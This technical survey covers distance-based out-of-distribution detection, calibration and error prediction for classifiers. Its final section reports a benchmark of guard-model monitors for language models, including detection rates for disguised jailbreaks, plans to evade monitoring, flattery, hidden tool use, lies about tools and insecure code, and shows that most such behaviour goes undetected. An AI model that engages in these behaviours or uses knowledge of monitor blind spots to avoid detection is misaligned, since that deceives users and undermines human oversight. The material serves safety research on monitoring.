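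| Some classes much denser than others | Local outlier factor | Needs stored examples and more computation |
| Few features and plenty of examples | Kernel density | Sensitive to the bandwidth |
| Few features, when the aim is to catch errors | Trust score | Does not distinguish borderline inputs from very distant ones |
| Both borderline and distant inputs are of interest | Distance-based surprise adequacy | A high score does not show which kind of input it is |
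| Both near and far OOD inputs expected | Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance combined | Can do worse than the better of the two alone |

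## Turning distance into a confidence level and a threshold

An operator can't judge from a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.7 alone whether to trust a prediction, because 0.7 may be typical of ordinary test images in one network and larger than almost everything seen in testing in another. Distances also have no upper limit, unlike probabilities. If the features of each class were exactly Gaussian, squared Mahalanobis distance would follow a chi-squared distribution, and a formula could convert it to a confidence level. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on real features and rejected it, so converting distances using data is safer.

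How to convert distance into confidence depends on what the operator wants to know. A conformal p-value measures how unusual an input is, as the share of familiar inputs that are at least as far from the training data. The error rate among past inputs at a similar distance estimates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. A regression estimates the chance of error from both distance and softmax confidence.

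### Why the data must be held out

Every method of converting distance into a confidence level or a threshold needs inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the distance. With nearest-neighbour distance, for example, each training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold based on the training examples would also be zero and would flag every new input. Excluding each example from its own search only partly solves the problem, because training has already pulled those examples towards others of their class.

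Mahalanobis distance has a similar bias because the covariance matrix fits the training examples better than new ones. With two training examples per feature, a new input from the same Gaussian as the training examples has, on average, about twice their squared distance. With ten examples per feature, its squared distance is about 11% larger than theirs.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by purpose. It used 45,000 to train the network, 2,000 to select the best version of it, and three separate sets of 1,000 to compute the class centres, fit a regression and set thresholds. It kept the official test images for the final evaluation.

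### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied the conversion to p-values in detail. A developer:

1. fits the distance score $s$ on the training data;
2. computes the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ held-out familiar inputs, the calibration set;
3. computes the score of each new input $x$ and counts how many calibration inputs lie at least as far away:

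$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 calibration inputs lie at least as far from the training data as the new input, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Both counts include the new input.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under this assumption, the new input's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 2% chance of being among the 20 farthest. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore raises a false alarm on at most 5% of familiar inputs. This limit holds even when the distance score is poor, although a poor score catches fewer unfamiliar inputs.

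This conversion needs no class labels, but someone has to make sure that the calibration set contains only familiar inputs. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the input has a 2% chance of being familiar, because that chance also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the p-value doesn't account for.

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution, which gives these approximate ranges for a threshold of 0.05:

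| Calibration inputs | False-alarm rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) checked the theory on photographs of house numbers. Across 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each, the false-alarm rates varied as predicted. For developers who need more certainty, Bates and colleagues provide a correction that raises the p-values enough for the false-alarm limit to hold in, say, 90% of calibration sets, but it makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

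### The error rate at each distance

To estimate the chance of error, a developer needs held-out inputs with correct labels. The simplest method is to sort them by distance, divide them into bins of equal size and compute the share of wrong predictions in each bin. The estimate for a new input is the error rate of its bin. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), a study of software that looks for security flaws, uses ten such bins.

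Chow's rule gives a threshold for these error rates. If a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, people review every item in the bins with error rates above 20%.

The estimates are rough unless there are many labels. If a bin holds 100 inputs and 3 of the predictions are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. The last bin also has no outer edge, so an input ten times farther away than any labelled one still receives that bin's error rate, with no data to support it.

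Gogulapati shows how requiring a guarantee on the error rate limits the number of images accepted. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among accepted calibration images and computes an upper limit on the true error rate, adjusted for having tried 315 rules. It then picks the rule that accepts the most images among those whose upper limit is below the 5% target. With 1,000 labelled images, the best rule based on distance from the predicted class's centre accepted 62% of the test images, and the best rule based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities accepted 85%. With 250 labelled images, no distance threshold met the target, but an entropy rule still accepted 71%.

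### Combining distance with softmax confidence

Distance can correct softmax confidence even when that confidence seems accurate on average. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that reports a confidence of 0.7 for every input. It is right on 90% of the half that lie close to other inputs and 50% of the half that lie in sparse regions. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the expected calibration error is zero, but the confidence is 0.2 too low for the first half and 0.2 too high for the second.

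They looked for this pattern in 504 ImageNet networks by comparing predictions made with the same confidence on images from dense and sparse regions. More than 80% of the networks showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one constant, barely reduced the difference.

One remedy is to make bins by distance and confidence together, and to move each prediction's confidence towards the accuracy of its bin:

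$$\text{new confidence} = \text{old confidence} + \lambda\,(\text{accuracy in bin} - \text{mean confidence in bin})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ in the example gives the correct values of 0.9 and 0.5. Xiong and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.5$ because accuracies measured on small bins are unreliable, and this setting gives 0.8 and 0.6. A second version replaces the bins with smooth density estimates. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs in which many species are rare, it reduced the expected calibration error from 4.9% to 0.8%.

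A logistic regression needs fewer labels than a grid of bins. It fits

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

where $c$ is the softmax confidence, $s$ is the distance, and the developer estimates the coefficients from held-out predictions marked right or wrong. Adding distance this way can do harm. In Gogulapati's experiment, a regression on confidence and entropy had an error AUROC of 0.924, and adding distance lowered it to 0.881. When the system accepted the half of the test images it trusted most, entropy alone let through 8 errors and the regression with distance let through 34.

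The likely cause is that most confidences were extremely close to 1 (mean 0.981). Tiny differences among them still helped rank the predictions, but the regression gave distance enough weight to override those differences. Gogulapati offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. The experiment also used a single training run and only 76 errors to fit the regression. Its simple distance measure ignored correlations between features, so a better one might have helped.

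Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, avoid the crowding near 1 by turning both signals into percentiles. They first remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most, because distance in those directions mostly repeats what softmax confidence already captures. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance to the 100th-nearest training example of the predicted class. Then they compute two shares among correctly classified validation inputs: $q_c$, the share with lower confidence than the new input, and $q_s$, the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

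$$w \ln q_c + (1-w) \ln q_s$$

and a low score suggests an error. They choose $w$ on labelled familiar images. It came out between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence still dominates.

In 379 of 385 tests on shifted images, the combined score had an error AUROC at least as high as that of softmax confidence, and in the other six it was lower by at most 0.0002. The gains were small, with the average rising from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest network and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one of the strongest. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method fails when a shifted input looks like a typical member of the wrong class. Their score only ranks predictions, so a developer who wants a probability still has to bin the scores.

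Another option is to let distance change the softmax calculation itself. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, divide an input's logits by a number that grows with its nearest-neighbour distances $s_l$ in several layers:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l, \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

They fit the weights on labelled familiar data. The aeroplane that looked like a cat had logits 4 apart and a confidence of 0.98. If its distance makes $S = 4$, the gap shrinks to 1 and the confidence falls to 0.73. A cat close to the training data, with $S = 1$, keeps its confidence of 0.98. The predicted class never changes, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order.

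Adding this step before temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error, averaged over clean and corrupted ImageNet images, from 4.5% to 3.5% for a ResNet-152 and from 7.2% to 4.4% for a larger pretrained network. For a vision transformer, the error fell from 4.2% to 3.8%, which was no better than leaving the network's confidence unadjusted.

### What remains valid after a shift

| Conversion | Labels needed | Guarantee on familiar data | After a shift |
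|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | None, but the inputs must be familiar | A limit on false alarms | No limit on false alarms for harmlessly changed inputs, and no promise to detect harmful ones |
| Error rate in distance bins | Correct class for each held-out input | An estimate whose precision depends on bin size | Valid only if the error rate at each distance stays the same |
| Regression on distance and confidence | Correct class for each held-out input | None unless a separate labelled set tests it | Valid only if the fitted relation still holds |

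Even covariate shift can make the error rates wrong, because very different inputs can share the same distance. Suppose that half the images at distance 5 are dark, with an error rate of 10%, and half are blurred, with an error rate of 50%. The measured error rate for that bin is 30%. If a scratched lens later blurs all the images at that distance, the true rate is 50%, although neither the classifier nor the correct labels have changed.

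For conformal p-values, weighting can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs. *ConfHit* (2026) gives a formula from Jin and Candès in which each calibration input counts $w(x_i)$ times, where $w$ is how many times more common such inputs have become:

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Suppose night photographs rise from 10% of inputs to 40%. Each night photograph then has a weight of 4, and each daytime one a weight of 2/3. The calibration set has 100 night and 900 daytime photographs. Of these, 30 night and 19 daytime photographs are at least as far from the training data as a new night photograph. The new photograph's unweighted p-value is just under 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 flags it. Weighting raises the p-value to 0.14, so the photograph passes.

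In practice developers have to estimate the weights, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. The Python package *nonconform*, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), can estimate them with logistic regression. Weighting doesn't help with a new class, since no calibration inputs resemble it.

The p-values can also show, without any labels, that the data has started to shift. On familiar data they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05. If 12% do so for a week, the inputs have probably changed. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) turns nearest-neighbour distances into p-values in this way and accumulates the evidence over time, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. After an alarm, a developer can collect new labels and recompute the error rates.

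### One threshold or one per class

A single threshold can have the right overall false-alarm rate and still flag some classes far more often than others. For example, with ten equally common classes, a threshold might flag 2% of the members of each of nine compact classes and 32% of the members of a more varied tenth class. The overall rate is 5%, but nearly two thirds of the false alarms come from the varied class.

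Setting a separate threshold for each class corrects this. The developer groups the calibration inputs by predicted class, since the true class of a new input is unknown, and computes p-values within each group. But the groups can be small. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 100 classes, each class has about ten. The smallest possible p-value for a class with $n$ calibration inputs is $1/(n+1)$, so a class needs at least 19 before a new input can reach 0.05, and several hundred before its false-alarm rate is reliable. A sensible compromise is to give common classes their own thresholds and pool the rare ones.

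### How many flags are false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are novel. A threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of novel ones:

| | Inputs | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Novel | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

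Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are novel. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% for half the flags to be novel, assuming the detector still catches 80.

Catching 80% may be optimistic. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds that accept 95% of familiar inputs also accept 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones on a standard benchmark. If the detector accepted 60% of the 100 novel inputs, it would catch 40, and only 7% of the inputs it flagged would be novel.

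The number of flags also changes from day to day, while the number of reviewers usually doesn't. Operators can instead review a fixed number of the farthest inputs, such as 200. How many novel inputs this finds depends on how the distances are distributed. As an illustration, suppose that familiar and novel inputs both have Gaussian scores with the same spread, far enough apart for the threshold to catch 80% of novel inputs:

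| Novel inputs that day | Flags from the threshold | Novel inputs among the flags | Novel inputs among the 200 farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 575 | 80 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 800 | 196 |

On the ordinary day, reviewing the 200 farthest inputs finds about three quarters as many novel inputs as reviewing everything beyond the threshold, for about a third of the work. On the day with 1,000 novel inputs, nearly all of the 200 reviewed inputs are novel, but about 800 others go unreviewed, and reviewers can't tell this from their workload because it stays at 200. A system can combine the two rules by withholding its prediction on every input beyond the threshold and having people review the farthest 200.

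A third rule limits the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th p-value is at most $\alpha j/m$, and flags the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of false flags at or below $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. When novel inputs are rare, however, the procedure can miss most of them. In the Gaussian example with 100 novel inputs, a 10% limit produces about 14 flags a day and misses about 87 of the novel inputs. It also needs p-values near 0.00014, which require a calibration set of at least 7,000.

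The rules so far set no limit on how many novel inputs pass. Vishwakarma and colleagues set one with a system that first sends every input to a person. As labels arrive, it computes an upper bound on the share of novel inputs that each threshold would let through, and it relaxes the threshold only while that bound stays below a target such as 5%. It also sends a small random sample of accepted inputs to people, because otherwise nobody would discover the novel inputs that pass. If it checks one accepted input in ten, each novel input found there counts as ten. The guarantee holds however common novel inputs are, though learning takes longer when they are rare. It requires the kind of novel input to stay the same. *ASAT* (2025), which also updates the scoring function, has the same limitation and suggests restarting after a detected change.

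### Deciding which machine labels can stand

When a classifier labels a large collection, the team wants to know which labels it can keep without a human check. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, introduced a method for this, Conformal Labeling, in October 2025. It reverses the usual conformal test by comparing each new prediction with known mistakes:

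1. People label a random sample of $n$ inputs from the collection, and $n_0$ of the machine's labels turn out to be wrong.
2. For each of the remaining $m$ inputs, the method computes the machine's uncertainty, normally 1 minus the softmax confidence.
3. The p-value of a machine label is roughly the share of the $n_0$ mistakes that had even lower uncertainty. A small value means that the machine is more certain than it usually is when wrong.
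4. The method sorts the p-values and keeps the first $j$ labels, for the largest $j$ that satisfies

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha\, j\,(n+1)}{m\,(n_0+1)}$$

5. People, or a stronger model, label the rest.

The condition uses an estimate of how many errors would get through. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled labels are wrong and 10,000 inputs remain. About 2,000 of the remaining labels would then be wrong. Keeping every label with a p-value up to 0.2 would keep about a fifth of those mistakes, or 400. If 5,000 labels qualify, about 8% of them are wrong, which satisfies a target of $\alpha = 10\%$.

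Huang and colleagues proved that the expected share of wrong labels among those kept is at most $\alpha$ if the sample and the remaining inputs come from the same distribution, which random sampling from the collection ensures. This guarantee also covers new classes already in the collection, since the classifier's mistakes on them show up in the sample. It doesn't cover inputs that arrive later from a changed source.

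With 1,000 sampled labels and a target of 10%, the average results over 1,000 repetitions were:

| Task and model | Wrong labels overall | Labels kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 26.7% | 64.6% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 40.4% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU), Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 72.4% | 10.0% |

A single run can miss the 10% target. On the exam questions, the share of wrong labels exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, but it was at most 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With a sample of only 100, it was at most 13.9% in nine runs out of ten. The error rate can also differ between groups. On three exam subjects, the overall rate met the target but the rate for machine learning questions did not. Applying the method separately to each subject fixed this.

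To test the method under covariate shift, Huang and colleagues took the labelled sample from ordinary ImageNet images and applied the ResNet-34 to artificially brightened ones:

| Test images | Accuracy | Wrong among labels kept | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.3% | 9.9% | 79.6% |
| Mildest brightening | 69.0% | 11.7% | 81.4% |
| Strongest brightening | 52.8% | 11.8% | 72.1% |

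They call the method robust to moderate shift. Between the mildest and strongest brightening, the error rate stayed nearly constant while accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, but the error rate exceeded the 10% target even at the mildest level. The test also covers only one kind of corruption, under which softmax confidence apparently fell along with accuracy. The method could do much worse under a shift that produces confident mistakes.

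A distance score could replace softmax confidence in step 2 without affecting the guarantee, though Huang and colleagues did not test one. The choice of score determines how many correct labels the method keeps. On ImageNet with a 10% target, softmax confidence kept 80% of them and an energy score kept only 51%. Distance is therefore worth using here only if it separates right predictions from wrong ones at least as well as softmax confidence.

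## Testing whether distance predicts errors

A developer can test whether distance predicts a classifier's errors by running the classifier on labelled inputs from sources absent from training, then comparing how far the correctly and incorrectly classified inputs are from the training data. The test should also show whether distance predicts errors better than softmax confidence does, or improves error prediction when combined with it.

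### A test procedure

1. Before training, set aside all the data from some sites, projects or time periods. From the remaining sources, set aside a random sample as the familiar test set.
2. Use some of the held-out groups to choose the layer, the distance and $k$. Keep the others for the final test.
3. Label a random sample of inputs from every group, close and distant alike.
4. For each labelled input, record the distance, the softmax confidence and whether the prediction was right.
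5. Compute the OOD AUROC, which compares the held-out groups with the familiar set. Separately, compute the error AUROC, which compares wrong predictions with right ones, both within each group and for all the groups together.
6. Sort the inputs into ten equal bins by distance and plot the accuracy in each.
7. Plot the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted, once using distance as the score and once using softmax confidence.
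8. Sort the inputs into bins of nearly equal softmax confidence, and compute the error AUROC of distance inside each bin.

Holding out whole groups matters because a random split puts code from the same project, or scans from the same machine, in both the training and test sets, so few test inputs are far from the training data. Holding out several groups also helps, because a thousand images from one new hospital give a precise accuracy for that hospital, but accuracy at other new hospitals may differ.

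The error AUROC within each group can differ greatly from the pooled one. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar images and 60% of images from a new hospital. Every image from the new hospital is more distant than every familiar one, but within each group, distance is unrelated to errors. With equal numbers of images from each group, the pooled error AUROC is 0.75, although it is 0.5 within each. The score can show that predictions are less reliable at the new hospital, but it can't help staff there decide which ones to check.

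Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a check like step 8 on a different score. They measured how much an image's logits changed when they slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered the image. Among ordinary images with a similar gap between the top two logits, this change predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, so it added almost no information beyond the logits. It helped on images with added noise, but the gain did not carry over to other kinds of shift. Step 8 therefore belongs in the final test, on groups not used for earlier choices.

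Rounding can put softmax confidence at an unfair disadvantage. In 32-bit arithmetic, two-class predictions with logit gaps of 18 and 25 both get a confidence of exactly 1, so the score cannot rank them. For this reason, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues recommend 64-bit precision in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022).

### Risk–coverage curves

The plot in step 7 is called a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the classifier's prediction, and risk is the error rate among those. For $N$ inputs with distances $s_i$ and a threshold $t$,

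$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le t \text{ and prediction } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : s_i \le t\}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. The risk is about 10% at any coverage if the score is useless, and zero up to 90% coverage if the score is perfect. If reviewers can check 200 inputs, the relevant point on the curve is 80% coverage. A risk of 6% there means that 48 of the 800 accepted inputs are wrong and the reviewers see the other 52 errors.

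Jaeger and colleagues used the area under this curve, AURC, to compare scores without fixing a threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the few errors made with the highest confidence. Among 1,000 predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error ranked 500th. In a CIFAR-10 example, many of the highest-confidence errors were on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, so AURC may partly reflect mistakes in the labels.

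Their alternative, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of accepted ones, and averages this share over all levels of coverage. An error ranked first then counts only twice as much as one ranked 500th. If $a$ is the accuracy and $A$ the error AUROC,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the penalty for ranking errors badly, and the second is what remains even with a perfect confidence score. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of the 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets.

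### A test on software-vulnerability detectors

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, October 2026) applies much of this procedure to classifiers that look for security flaws. It uses 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contains a function with a memory or resource flaw and its repaired version, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising a project's style. The 845 test pairs include whole projects absent from training, flaws disclosed in 2024 and new patterns of repair, as well as two familiar groups.

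The main classifier was CodeBERT, a small encoder for program code, fine-tuned to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Its accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best distance for finding unfamiliar code was the cosine distance to the nearest training example, computed from whitened features in the third layer. Its OOD AUROC averaged 0.739 over the three unfamiliar groups. A simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between features averaged 0.547.

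Accuracy fell with distance, from 0.834 in the nearest tenth of the test functions to 0.479 in the farthest. The share of repaired functions that the classifier wrongly flagged as vulnerable rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. Yet distance predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.593.

Ievtushenko and colleagues also used CodeBERT distances to predict the errors of a second classifier, built on the much larger model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its accuracy fell from 0.680 in the nearest tenth of inputs to 0.539 in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Distance had an error AUROC of 0.556.

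They conclude that distance and confidence are complementary measures of reliability. The model's average confidence does stay nearly constant as the code becomes less familiar. But confidence could still separate right from wrong predictions within each bin, and they report no error AUROC for confidence. The study therefore doesn't establish whether distance finds errors better than confidence does, or whether adding distance to confidence helps find them.

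### How a steep gradient and a weak ranking coexist

The drop from 0.834 to 0.479 compares only the two extremes. Ievtushenko and colleagues also give the accuracy for the nearest three tenths (71.6%), the farthest four tenths (53.4%) and the whole test set, and from these one can work out what happens in between:

| Functions, by distance | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 83.4% | 4% |
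| Next two tenths | 65.7% | 18% |
| Next three tenths | 61.9% | 30% |
| Next three tenths | 55.2% | 35% |
| Farthest tenth | 47.9% | 13% |

The error AUROC compares randomly chosen wrong predictions with randomly chosen right ones. In about 65% of these comparisons, both predictions come from the middle eight tenths, where accuracy changes slowly. Treating accuracy as constant within each row of the table gives an AUROC of 0.60, close to the measured 0.593.

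Distance also doesn't indicate which individual predictions are wrong, even for the functions farthest from the training data, where about half are. Paired functions make this harder because they are nearly identical and probably lie at similar distances. In the unseen projects, the classifier got both functions right in 18.9% of pairs and had an accuracy of 51.7%. These figures imply that in about two thirds of pairs it gave both functions the same answer, which was right for one and wrong for the other.

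Ranking inputs by distance would help an operator only slightly. Reviewing the farthest tenth would catch 13% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. If the operator accepted only the nearest three tenths, 28% of the accepted predictions would still be wrong. By the AUGRC formula, ranking by distance lowers the average share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong from 19.3% to 17.1%, whereas a perfect ranking would lower it to 7.4%. The relation between distance and errors may still help estimate the classifier's reliability on a large batch of distant code.

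Comparing groups also gives reason for caution, because the group farthest from the training data did not have the lowest accuracy. Code with flaws disclosed in 2024 was farthest, at an average distance of 0.705, and the classifier's accuracy on it was 0.574. Code from unseen projects was closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy was lower, at 0.517. Repaired functions from these projects tended to lie nearer the centre of the vulnerable class than that of the repaired class, and the classifier wrongly flagged just over half of them. On the 2024 code, its main error was missing real flaws. Accuracy also differed between types of flaw with similar average distances. It was 0.722 for functions that write outside their allotted memory (average distance 0.546) and 0.542 for those that use memory after releasing it (0.566).

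Ievtushenko and colleagues chose the layer, the number of neighbours and the other settings using the same test groups as for all these results. The OOD AUROC of 0.739 is therefore the best of many attempts and probably somewhat high. The choice of layer made little difference, since layers three to five all scored between 0.734 and 0.739, but using 100 neighbours instead of one lowered the best result to 0.598. The error AUROC is less affected by this problem because they did not choose the settings to maximise it. However, they had no separate test group to confirm either figure.

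### Comparisons with softmax confidence on images

Image studies have compared distance with softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues observed that several research fields shared the goal of detecting a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately. Work on misclassification often left out changes in the data, while work on OOD detection often left out errors on familiar inputs. The team compared methods from all these fields under a range of realistic shifts and found that softmax confidence was the best overall. Mahalanobis distance helped mainly with new classes that looked very different from the training data.

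Newer networks and distances have not reversed this result. Shin and Kim tested detectors on ImageNet classifiers using 77 sets of altered or unusual images, and computed the error AUROC separately for each set. The averages for three of their networks were:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
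| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

No distance score beat softmax confidence on any of the three. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis result is below 0.5, so wrong predictions tended to lie closer to the training data than right ones. Each set contains one kind of shift (and, for artificial corruptions, one level of severity), so a distance score can't improve its result here by separating harder sets from easier ones. This version of the test is stricter, and it is the relevant one for an operator whose inputs have all shifted in the same way.

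The trust score comes closest, probably because it measures some of the same things as softmax confidence. Shin and Kim found that comparing an input with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved a distance score's error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. A score that predicts errors well alone may therefore add little to softmax confidence, which is why step 8 is necessary.

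Adding distance to softmax confidence helps some networks more than others. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. On ordinary images, softmax confidence had an error AUROC of 0.878 in one version and 0.865 in the other. Adding their distance score raised the average error AUROC on shifted images by 0.08 percentage points in the first version and 0.42 in the second. A developer can therefore first check how well softmax confidence ranks errors on familiar data, and expect distance to add little if the ranking is already good.

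*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the rankings of confidence scores as unstable across datasets, architectures and training methods. A published comparison can therefore only suggest which scores to try.

### Medical images

Softmax confidence has also been hard to beat in medicine. In *Failure detection in medical image classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker found that none of the scores they tested consistently outperformed it on familiar data. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested scores on skin photographs, chest X-rays, lung scans and microscope images, including damaged images, images from different hospitals and unfamiliar forms of disease. The best method overall was a variant of softmax confidence that averages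 several predictions, each made with different units of the network switched off at random. But none of the scores prevented confident errors reliably enough for clinical use.

The study did not test a distance score, but its results show why one held-out site isn't enough. One score performed best on skin photographs from a cancer centre in New York but poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona. The kind of shift mattered even more. For skin photographs, the AURC of softmax confidence was 0.5% on familiar data, 0.8% on average for new hospitals and 49.3% for new types of lesion. A developer who tested only on new hospitals would have had no warning of the poor result on new types of lesion.

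Bungert and colleagues also plotted the network's features, and some malignant lesions from the New York centre lay deep among the benign ones. These lesions were unusually small, bright and round, like many benign lesions in the training data, and the network classified them as benign with high confidence. Their distance from the training data, measured in the same features, would probably also have been small. The plot can't confirm this, because it compresses the features into three dimensions, which can distort distances.

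The reverse mismatch occurs in segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour instead of naming a class. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that networks segmented some scans from sources unlike the training data well, and failed on some familiar scans of kidney tumours and of patients with Covid.

### Monitors for language models

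In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested distance alongside a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation between a user and a language model and estimates whether the language model behaved unsafely. It's hard to find a kind of bad behaviour that commercial guard models haven't been trained on, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a limited set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of bad behaviour left out of the training data.

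For the distance score, they fitted one Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations. They then added a multiple of each conversation's Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. The multiple was the largest that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the unfamiliar test sets had no influence on it. The alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, the monitors detected these shares of unsafe conversations:

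| Behaviour of the language model | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Plans to evade monitoring | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Flatters the user to an extreme degree | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Tries to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hides its use of a software tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lies about a failed or missing tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
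| Writes insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 38.8% to 44.8% when familiar unsafe conversations were included, and from 31.3% to 38.1% over the seven unfamiliar sets alone. Adding perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, raised the overall average slightly further, to 45.7%. In another family of models, the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger used alone.

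Distance helped most with disguised requests. For the last three behaviours, where the guard model was nearly useless, adding distance raised detection several times over, but the two together still missed more than 90% of the unsafe conversations. The relative gains were smallest for flattery and control. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, these two behaviours lay along the same line as familiar conversations, while lies about tools and insecure code lay far from it. They suggest that where unfamiliar conversations look familiar, the features have lost distinctions that did not matter for the training data, as in feature collapse.

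The distance score also caused false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none, but the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The combination was much more likely to flag a harmless Swahili conversation than a typical unsafe one. Perplexity gave much of the same improvement (an average of 43.1%) while flagging only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

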